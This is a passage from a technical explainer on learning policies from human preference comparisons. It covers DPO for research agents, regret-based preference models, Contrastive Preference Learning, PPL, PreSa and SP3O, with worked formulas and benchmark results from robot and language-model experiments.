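DPO improved every score by 1.0 to 3.9 points, but most of the agent's performance came from imitation. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a strong research agent does not need online reinforcement learning. Their comparisons support this only in part. WebExplorer leads on three of the six benchmarks, and WebSailor-v2, a 30-billion-parameter agent, gained 6.7 to 15.8 points from online reinforcement learning on four of the six. DeepDive, however, gained almost nothing from it.

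The case for offline training is stronger on cost. When the team tried GRPO on an agent of this size, 50 training steps cost about \$350 in search fees, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes. DPO had no search fees during training, but the searches used to record its trajectories also cost money. At the paper's price of \$1 per 1,000 searches, 33,000 trajectories with 11 tool calls each would have cost up to about \$360. The team had to pay this only once, and others can reuse the published data.

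A research agent also breaks a condition that simplified DPO's derivation, because search engines and web pages add randomness that the model does not control. One attempt may beat another only because a search happened to return a useful page. The formula for the best policy would then make the whole lucky trajectory more likely, including the search result, but the agent can only change the probability of its own words. Contrastive Preference Learning and SP3O are other ways to train multi-step behaviour without a reward model.

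## Contrastive Preference Learning and SP3O: multi-step behaviour without a reward model

Most algorithms that learn from clips make the partial-return assumption, which is that the labeller tends to prefer the clip with the larger sum of rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) argue in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that people do not judge this way. Suppose a robot loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a door. One two-step clip shows it walking towards the door, and another shows it walking away. Neither clip reaches the door, so both total −2, and the partial-return model predicts that a labeller is equally likely to choose either, although almost anyone would choose the first.

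In another of their examples, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash. In the other clip, the car avoids a crash but gets scraped. The partial-return model favours the first clip because the scrape lowers the second clip's reward, while the crash happens too late to lower the first's.

### Judging by regret

Knox and colleagues propose that people compare clips by how far the agent's decisions fall short of the best ones. They call this shortfall the *regret* of a clip:

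$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \big(V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big)$$

Here $V^*$ and $Q^*$ are the value and the Q-function of the best possible policy. Each term is the advantage of an action with its sign reversed, so it measures what the action costs compared with the best one available. The probability of preferring the first clip is again a logistic function, now of the difference in regret:

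$$\hat P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-(\text{regret}(\sigma^2) - \text{regret}(\sigma^1))\big)}$$

If nothing in the environment is random, the values of the intermediate states cancel, so the regret is the value of the starting state minus the sum of the rewards in the clip and the value of the final state. Suppose the door is 10 steps away, so the starting state is worth −10. Two steps towards the door give a total reward of −2 and end in a state worth −8, so the regret is $-10 - (-2 - 8) = 0$. Two steps away also give −2 but end in a state worth −12, so the regret is 4. The model predicts that a person will choose the first clip 98% of the time.

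Regret also corrects for the starting point. A robot that begins upright starts in a high-value state, but it still has to act well to have low regret. The two models make the same predictions if both clips start in the same state, run until the task ends and involve no randomness.

Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret determine a reward function with the same best policies as the labeller's own. Comparisons based on partial return may not do so if the labeller never makes mistakes, if runs can differ in length, or if clips are a single step long. One reason they can fail when runs differ in length is that the Bradley-Terry formula leaves a constant undetermined. Regret fixes this constant, because a clip of perfect decisions always has a regret of zero.

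They also collected human comparisons in a grid world. The regret model predicted these comparisons better than the partial-return model, and the rewards fitted with it tended to produce better policies. This evidence comes from one simple, deterministic task in which people could fairly easily see the best move. The regret model assumes that the labeller can recognise good decisions, which is less likely when the task is unfamiliar.

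### Lucky outcomes and trained labellers

The regret model differs from a closely related model when outcomes are random. Suppose a lottery ticket costs 1 and pays 100 with a probability of 1 in 200. Buying it loses 0.5 on average, so the regret of buying is 0.5 whether or not the ticket wins. A person who judges clips by their outcomes would still prefer a clip in which the ticket wins to one in which the player keeps the money.

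Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, call the outcome-based measure the *change in expected return*. It adds the rewards in the clip to the value of the final state and subtracts the value of the starting state. The winning ticket scores +99 by this measure. Without randomness, the change in expected return equals the negative of the regret, so the grid-world experiment could not show which measure people use.

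Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then asked whether labellers can learn to judge by whichever measure an algorithm assumes. They tried three interventions on a driving game with coins and a goal:

- Showing people the calculated regret or partial return of each clip brought their answers close to the intended model. This is only a proof of concept, because the calculation needs the reward that the labels are supposed to reveal.
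- Training people in one of the models also worked well. When they had to apply the training to a new task, however, one of the two models no longer described their answers, possibly because the work was too tiring.
- Changing only the wording of the question moved answers in the intended direction, but the effect was significant only for some models in some settings.

People's answers depend partly on the instructions they get. Christiano and colleagues told labellers to judge only the clip itself, which pushes answers towards partial return. A team using the regret model would need different instructions, and labellers who know the task well enough to follow them.

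### Turning advantages into probabilities

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, use the regret model to train a policy directly on comparisons of clips. Their method, CPL, has no reward model, Q-function or value network. It relies on an entropy bonus like the one in soft actor-critic, which rewards a policy for keeping its actions varied:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(r(s_t,a_t) - \alpha \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\big)\Big]$$

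The temperature $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. With this objective, the best policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to $e^{Q^*/\alpha}$:

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q^*(s,a)/\alpha}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q^*(s,a')/\alpha}}, \qquad V^*(s) = \alpha \log \sum_{a'} e^{Q^*(s,a')/\alpha}$$

The denominator of the first formula is $e^{V^*(s)/\alpha}$. Substituting it and taking the logarithm gives

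$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s)$$

Suppose a state has two actions with Q-values of 1.0 and 0.9, and $\alpha = 0.1$. The value of the state is $0.1 \ln(e^{10} + e^{9}) \approx 1.031$, slightly above the better action's Q-value because of the bonus for variety. The advantages are therefore −0.031 and −0.131. The best policy takes the actions with probabilities 0.731 and 0.269, and 0.1 times the logarithm of each probability equals that action's advantage.

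The regret of a clip is the sum of its advantages with the sign reversed. CPL can therefore replace regret with the policy's log-probabilities. Leaving out the discount factor, which Hejna and colleagues set to 1 in their experiments, the predicted probability becomes

$$\hat P(\sigma^+ \succ \sigma^-) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\Big(-\alpha\big(\sum_t \log \pi(a^+_t \mid s^+_t) - \sum_t \log \pi(a^-_t \mid s^-_t)\big)\Big)}$$

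where $\sigma^+$ is the clip that the labeller preferred. Suppose that with $\alpha = 0.1$ the log-probabilities add up to −3 over the preferred clip and −8 over the other. The difference in scores is $0.1 \times 5 = 0.5$, and the model gives the labeller's choice a probability of 0.62. The loss is $-\ln 0.62 \approx 0.47$. Its gradient makes every action in the preferred clip more likely and every action in the other clip less likely, as in DPO. Training a policy becomes a classification problem in which the policy has to tell winning clips from losing ones.

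For a robot arm with a fixed amount of random variation in its actions, the log-probability simplifies further, and Hejna and colleagues used the negative squared distance between the policy's action and the recorded one. The sums of −3 and −8 then mean that the policy's actions are a total squared distance of 3 from those in the preferred clip and 8 from those in the other.

CPL also avoids the problem of an arbitrary constant in reward models, because adding the same amount to every log-probability would make the probabilities no longer sum to 1. Hejna and colleagues prove that every policy CPL can learn is the best one for some reward function, such as one that gives each action $\alpha$ times its log-probability under that policy. They also prove that with unlimited comparisons from a labeller who follows the regret model, CPL finds the best policy for that labeller's reward.

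PEBBLE and the offline methods learn a value function to work out which early actions lead to later rewards. CPL does not, because it relies on labellers to judge by regret, which already accounts for where each action leads. If they judge only what the clip shows, CPL might favour a leap that looks impressive but ends in a fall just after the clip.

### One-step clips and unseen actions

DPO is a special case of CPL. When a clip contains one decision and nothing follows it, the Q-value is the reward, and the advantage is $r(s,a) - V^*(s)$. If both options start from the same state, $V^*(s)$ cancels, so regret and partial return give the same prediction. Replacing the entropy bonus with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy then gives DPO's loss. With the same penalty, a longer clip's score is the sum of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over its steps, which extends DPO to tasks with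 many decisions. Regret and partial return can disagree on longer clips, which is one reason the dispute over preference models matters more for robots than for language models that answer a single prompt.

CPL also has the weakness that Xu and colleagues described in DPO. With a finite dataset, many policies can reach the same loss, and some of them mostly take actions that nobody has compared.

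Hejna and colleagues deal with this by multiplying the sum for the losing clip by a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the sums of −3 and −8 give a difference in scores of $0.1 \times (-3 + 4) = 0.1$ and a loss of 0.64. If the policy gave all the recorded actions lower probabilities, the sums might be −13 and −18. The gap would still be 5, so the ordinary loss would not change, but the adjusted difference would be $0.1 \times (-13 + 9) = -0.4$ and the loss would rise to 0.91. The adjusted loss is therefore lower for the policy that stays closer to the recorded behaviour. The team usually trained the policy to imitate the clips before training it on comparisons, which helped on some tasks and hurt on others.

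### Robot-arm tests with labels from the assumed model

Hejna and colleagues tested CPL on six Meta-World tasks. For each task they trained a policy until it succeeded about half the time, recorded its behaviour with added noise, and cut the recordings into clips of 64 steps. For *dense* labels they compared every clip with every other, so 2,500 clips gave about 3.1 million pairs. For *sparse* labels they used each clip in only one pair, so 20,000 clips gave 10,000 pairs. The table shows success rates for policies that received object positions instead of camera images, as reprinted in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (Cho, Ju and colleagues, 2025).

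| Task | Recorded runs | CPL, dense labels | CPL, sparse labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking from a bin | 55.6% | 80.0% | 83.2% |
| Pressing a button | 15.6% | 24.5% | 29.8% |
| Opening a door | 54.0% | 80.0% | 77.9% |
| Opening a drawer | 60.1% | 83.6% | 79.1% |
| Sliding a plate | 34.4% | 61.1% | 56.4% |
| Sweeping a block into a hole | 42.3% | 70.4% | 81.2% |

CPL improved on the recorded behaviour in every task. The two labelling schemes gave almost the same average, 66.6% and 67.9%, although the dense one used an eighth as many clips. A person could not answer 3.1 million queries one by one, but ranking 2,500 clips would imply all the answers and might take about 28,000 comparisons.

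The main competitor, P-IQL, fitted a reward model and then trained a policy with implicit Q-learning (IQL). With sparse labels, CPL beat the earlier methods on five of the six tasks. The difference was smaller when the policies learned from camera images. With dense labels, CPL beat P-IQL on four tasks and tied on one, and with sparse labels the two did about equally well on most tasks. PPO with a learned reward did not consistently beat CPL, even though PPO collected 3.84 million extra steps in the simulator.

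CPL also needed less compute than P-IQL. When learning from images, it used 2.1 million parameters and took 10.2 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 9.6 million parameters and 16.5 hours for P-IQL.

The scores are the peaks of the learning curves, averaged over neighbouring checkpoints and then over runs. Hejna and colleagues chose this measure because CPL, like other supervised methods, can overfit if trained too long. Someone with only logged data would have no simulator in which to test checkpoints and find the peak.

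A more serious limit is that the labels came from the regret model that CPL assumes. To calculate regret, the team trained a soft actor-critic agent until it always succeeded, then used its value estimates to score the clips. Several ways of estimating the advantage should have agreed in theory but gave different results in practice, so the team chose the one that agreed best with the others. The experiments therefore show that CPL can learn from a labeller who already knows how to do the task and judges approximately by regret, but they do not show that people label this way.

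The labels did not necessarily put P-IQL at a disadvantage, even though it assumes partial returns. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people judge by regret but an algorithm interprets their answers as partial returns. The algorithm learns the advantage function and uses it as a reward. Hejna and colleagues prove that, with the entropy bonus, this substitute has the same best policy as the true reward. It may even be easier to learn from, because an action's reward immediately reflects its long-term consequences. This may help explain why algorithms that assume partial returns often work with human labels.

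### Mixed results with human labels

Hejna and colleagues also tested CPL on four of the walking and hopping datasets that Kim and colleagues had labelled by hand. Because each dataset had only 100 or 500 comparisons, they trained a network to predict which of two whole clips a person would prefer, then used its predictions to label many more pairs for CPL. The network gives no reward to individual steps, but the method again relies on a learned model of the labeller. Scores run from 0 for a random policy to 100 for an expert.

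| Dataset | Reward model and IQL | Preference Transformer | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, with expert data | 99.9 ± 6.2 | 110.2 ± 0.8 | 109.2 ± 0.2 |
| Walker, replay data | 71.6 ± 5.9 | 76.6 ± 3.2 | 48.3 ± 3.7 |
| Hopper, with expert data | 88.6 ± 3.6 | 86.7 ± 6.8 | 109.1 ± 0.7 |
| Hopper, replay data | 60.2 ± 20.6 | 78.9 ± 10.3 | 72.4 ± 3.1 |

CPL averaged 84.8, between the plain reward model's 80.1 and the Preference Transformer's 88.1. Its largest lead was on the hopper with expert data, where the log contains much good behaviour to imitate. On the walker's replay data it did much worse than both other methods. Hejna and colleagues suspect that these labels did not follow the regret model, because one person produced them using rules planned in advance. That is plausible, but they did not test it, and CPL's lack of a value function could also hurt on a log of such varied quality.

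### When a poor policy made the clip

Cho and colleagues object that CPL misinterprets preferences over clips from poor policies. The advantage $Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$ is defined as if the agent acts perfectly after taking action $a$. But the agent in a recorded clip may have gone on to act badly, and a labeller may have judged the clip by what the agent actually achieved.

Suppose one path crosses a narrow bridge to a goal worth 20, and another follows a road to a goal worth 10. A skilled policy does better on the bridge, while a clumsy one falls off and does better on the road. If the log mixes clips from both policies, the comparisons contradict each other. An algorithm that assumes every clip came from the best policy can explain the contradiction only as chance, as if the bridge sometimes collapsed. Cho and colleagues call this problem *likelihood mismatch*.

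Their method, PPL, records which policy $\pi$ produced each clip and defines regret by what that policy would go on to achieve. With the entropy bonus, the score of an action becomes

$$Q^\pi(s,a) - V^*(s) = \alpha\big(\log \pi^*(a \mid s) - \bar D(s,a)\big)$$

where $\bar D(s,a)$ adds up, with discounting, how much $\pi$ differs from the best policy in the states it visits after the action. (The difference is the KL divergence between the two policies in each state.) If $\alpha = 0.1$ and the log-probability of an action is −1, the action scores −0.1 when a perfect policy took it. It scores −0.3 when the policy that took it has a $\bar D$ of 2. PPL can then attribute part of a bad result to what the policy does later and put less blame on the action itself.

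Training with this score also moves the learned policy towards the policy that produced the preferred clip and away from the one that produced the other clip. Calculating $\bar D$ exactly would require new runs from every recorded state, so PPL estimates it from the next few steps of the same clip. With zero steps of lookahead, PPL reduces to CPL.

Cho and colleagues made new Meta-World datasets, some from a single policy with a 50% success rate and others that also included data from a policy with a 20% success rate. The table gives success rates averaged over the same six tasks, with four runs per task.

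| Data and labels | Imitating preferred clips | Reward model and IQL | CPL | PPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One policy, dense | 58.4% | 62.7% | 50.9% | 68.2% |
| One policy, sparse | 55.4% | 68.7% | 51.1% | 71.7% |
| Two policies, dense | 42.7% | 52.3% | 34.1% | 57.5% |
| Two policies, sparse | 44.0% | 57.8% | 40.4% | 66.2% |

PPL had the best average on all four kinds of data, although the reward-model method opened the door more often on each. CPL did worse than simple imitation of the preferred clips. On the datasets that Hejna and colleagues released, however, PPL and CPL were almost equal. PPL averaged about 65% with dense labels and 63% with sparse ones, and CPL averaged 64% and 62% when Cho and colleagues reran it.

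Likelihood mismatch is probably only part of the explanation, because CPL also fell far behind on data from a single policy, where there are no conflicting policies to confuse. Cho and colleagues used noisier labels and kept the part of each run after the robot had succeeded, which Hejna and colleagues had cut off. Either change may have hurt CPL. They also kept CPL's method of generating labels, which scores clips by the values of a near-perfect agent, so the tests do not show that people take the recorded policy's later mistakes into account.

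Old logs often do not record which policy produced each run. PPL can then assume that the policy would always have taken the recorded actions. This assumption lowered performance slightly on data from one policy but much more on the mixed data, where the policy labels were supposed to help most.

When the agent gathers its own data, the policy behind each clip is known. In an online test on five Meta-World tasks, PPL performed about as well as PEBBLE with the same number of synthetic labels. PPL used 8.8% as many parameters and skipped PEBBLE's exploration phase. Cho and colleagues found that results depended heavily on how they chose the clips to compare.

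### Adding safety labels

A direct loss can also combine comparisons with other kinds of feedback. Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, add a yes-or-no label for whether each clip is safe. Like the DPO-style version of CPL, their method PreSa scores a clip by how much more likely the new policy is than a reference policy to take its actions. Training compares each score with the average over all clips, raising the scores of safe clips and lowering those of unsafe ones. The safety objective constrains the comparison loss, so PreSa needs no separate models of reward and danger. Gong and colleagues report that it beat offline methods that had access to the true rewards and costs, with both synthetic and human feedback. The labeller must still decide whether a short clip is unsafe, even though the danger may not yet be visible.

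### SP3O: fresh clips in every round

CPL learns from a fixed log, so its comparisons may not cover the behaviour of the policy it produces. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, collect new comparisons in every round instead. They keep the on-policy approach of PPO but replace its reward model and value network with votes on pairs of clips. Each round has four steps:

1. The current policy, which serves as the reference for this round, produces a batch of runs.
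2. The algorithm cuts the runs into clips of $L$ steps and pairs them at random. The two clips need not start in the same state.
3. Several people vote on each pair, and the algorithm converts their votes into an estimate of the difference in return.
4. The policy takes several training steps on these estimates. It then becomes the reference for the next round.

Step 3 inverts the Bradley-Terry formula to estimate the difference $D$ from the votes. If 7 of 10 people prefer the first clip, $D = \ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$. If 5 of 10 do, $D = 0$. Ten votes give only a rough estimate. With a 7-to-3 split, the standard error is about 0.69, and 50 votes with the same split would reduce it to about 0.31. A unanimous vote would imply an infinite difference, so the estimate needs a cap or more voters.

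Step 4 has to judge a changing policy by clips that the reference policy made. SP3O does this by *importance weighting*, which gives a clip more weight if the new policy is more likely than the reference to produce it. The estimated improvement of the new policy over its previous version is the average over all pairs of

$$D \prod_{k=1}^{L} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a^1_k \mid s^1_k)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^1_k \mid s^1_k)} \prod_{k=1}^{L} \frac{\pi_{\text{prev}}(a^2_k \mid s^2_k)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^2_k \mid s^2_k)}$$

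Suppose the winning clip has three steps and $D = 0.85$. At the start of a round all three policies are the same, so both products are 1 and the pair contributes 0.85. If training makes each winning action 10% more likely, the first product becomes $1.1^3 \approx 1.33$ and the contribution rises to 1.13. SP3O also uses every pair in reverse, with the losing clip first and $D = -0.85$. Making each losing action 10% less likely raises that contribution from −0.85 to −0.62.

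As in PPO, the algorithm clips each probability ratio, here to between 0.8 and 1.2. Replacing the clipping with a KL penalty worked less well on two of three simulated robots and about equally well on the third.

Short clips also help because each weight is a product over the steps. If the new policy is 2% more likely to take each recorded action, the weight is 1.5 for a clip of 20 steps and about 400 million for a run of 1,000 steps. A few long runs that happened to get very large weights would then dominate the estimate.

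### Judging how this policy would continue

Assmus and colleagues do not use the regret model, because a labeller may have no idea what the best policy would do. They also reject partial returns, which ignore everything after the clip. They assume instead that people add the rewards in the clip to their estimate of what the policy they are watching would collect afterwards. The score of a clip is

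$$\sum_{k=1}^{L-1} \gamma^{k-1} r(s_k,a_k) + \gamma^{L-1}\,\hat Q(s_L,a_L)$$

where $\hat Q$ is the current policy's own Q-value at the last step, plus an error of at most $\nu$. Suppose two clips of 20 steps contain equal rewards, but the policy would go on to collect 6 after the first clip and 3 after the second. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the scores differ by $0.99^{19} \times 3 \approx 2.5$, and 92% of people should prefer the first clip.

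The policy's future mistakes count in this model, as they do in PPL's. Judging clips this way seems more natural than judging regret, since a viewer who sees a robot wobble may well expect it to fall. But the labeller has to form that expectation from a short clip, and the policy changes every round.

Unlike regret, this score does not subtract the value of the starting state, so a clip can win because it began in a good position. This adds noise to a policy gradient but no systematic error, because the starting state doesn't depend on the actions that follow it. Assmus and colleagues prove that, when the new policy equals the reference, clips scored this way give the same gradient as whole runs, up to a constant factor.

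### Long clips or many short ones

The best clip length depends on how much footage people can watch. If they watch $N$ steps per round, the error in estimating the policy's value is, with probability $1-\delta$, at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{L}{N}\,\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}\cdot\frac{1}{1-\gamma} \;+\; \nu\,\gamma^{L-1}$$

The first term grows with clip length because longer clips mean fewer of them. The second term shrinks because a person who watches more of the run has less of the future to guess. With $\gamma = 0.99$, lengthening clips from 5 to 50 steps makes the first term 3.2 times as large and reduces the second by 36%. If people can watch more footage, the first term matters less and longer clips become worthwhile.

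Assmus and colleagues tested this on HalfCheetah, a simulated runner, with clips of 5 to 40 steps and six viewing budgets. The best clip length rose steadily with the budget, as the formula predicts. They averaged over 4,000 runs, so the trend is unlikely to be due to chance.

### SP3O against three other methods

The main experiments compared SP3O with three other methods that use no reward model. Online DPO applies DPO's loss to fresh runs. P3O, which SP3O extends, uses a similar weighted update but compares whole runs. ZPG compares runs from the policy and a slightly altered copy, then moves the policy towards the better version. Because the comparison shows only which version did better, ZPG cannot calculate how each parameter should change and usually improves more slowly.

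Each method trained three simulated robots for 100 rounds, with ten new runs per round and the same total footage for the labeller as online DPO and P3O. Assmus and colleagues varied how long each run lasted and averaged the results over 100 repetitions. With longer runs, the average reward per step changed as follows:

| Robot | SP3O | Online DPO | P3O | ZPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Rose | Rose | Stayed level | Fell |
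| HalfCheetah | Stayed level | Fell | Stayed level | Fell |
| Swimmer | Rose | Fell | Fell | Fell |

On the longest runs, SP3O beat every other method on each robot with at least one of its three clip lengths. A user would have to find that length, and testing several lengths requires more votes. Assmus and colleagues also left out robots whose runs often end early.

The labels again followed the method's own assumptions. A synthetic labeller scored each clip using the true rewards, including those the same run went on to collect after the clip ended. A person would have to guess those later rewards. The experiments show that SP3O learns well from such labels, but not how well it would learn from human guesses.

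### Fifty votes per pair

The synthetic labeller voted 50 times on every pair. Online DPO, P3O and ZPG got the same number of votes for each pair of runs, but cutting runs into clips produces many more pairs. With runs of 1,000 steps and clips of 20, SP3O compares 2,250 pairs per round. At 50 votes each, 100 rounds would take 11.25 million votes. If each vote took three seconds, the fastest average that Christiano and colleagues measured, labelling for one robot would take people more than 9,000 hours. Their 2017 algorithm, which uses a reward model, needed only 700 human labels per robot task.

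As in the method of Wang, Liu and Jin, the repeated answers have to come from different people. If those people want different things, a 70% vote share may reflect a disagreement about goals, but SP3O would treat it as a moderate difference in quality.

Assmus and colleagues trained GPT-J, an older language model with 6 billion parameters, to continue text prompts with less toxic language. They split each continuation into sentences and used a toxicity classifier to compare them. A single comparison, with no repeated votes, set each $D$ to +1 or −1. SP3O consistently beat online DPO and did about as well as P3O at the same distance from the original model. When the continuations grew from 64 to 256 tokens, SP3O reduced toxicity faster and the other two methods became slower. Toxicity is easy to judge one sentence at a time, but a sentence that is wrong only because it contradicts an earlier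 one would be harder to catch.

Assmus and colleagues acknowledge that SP3O's constant need for comparisons restricts it to settings where feedback is easy to get. They suggest using rules or another AI system as the labeller, or fitting a preference model to fewer human answers. The last option would reduce human labelling but could bring back many of the problems of a reward model.
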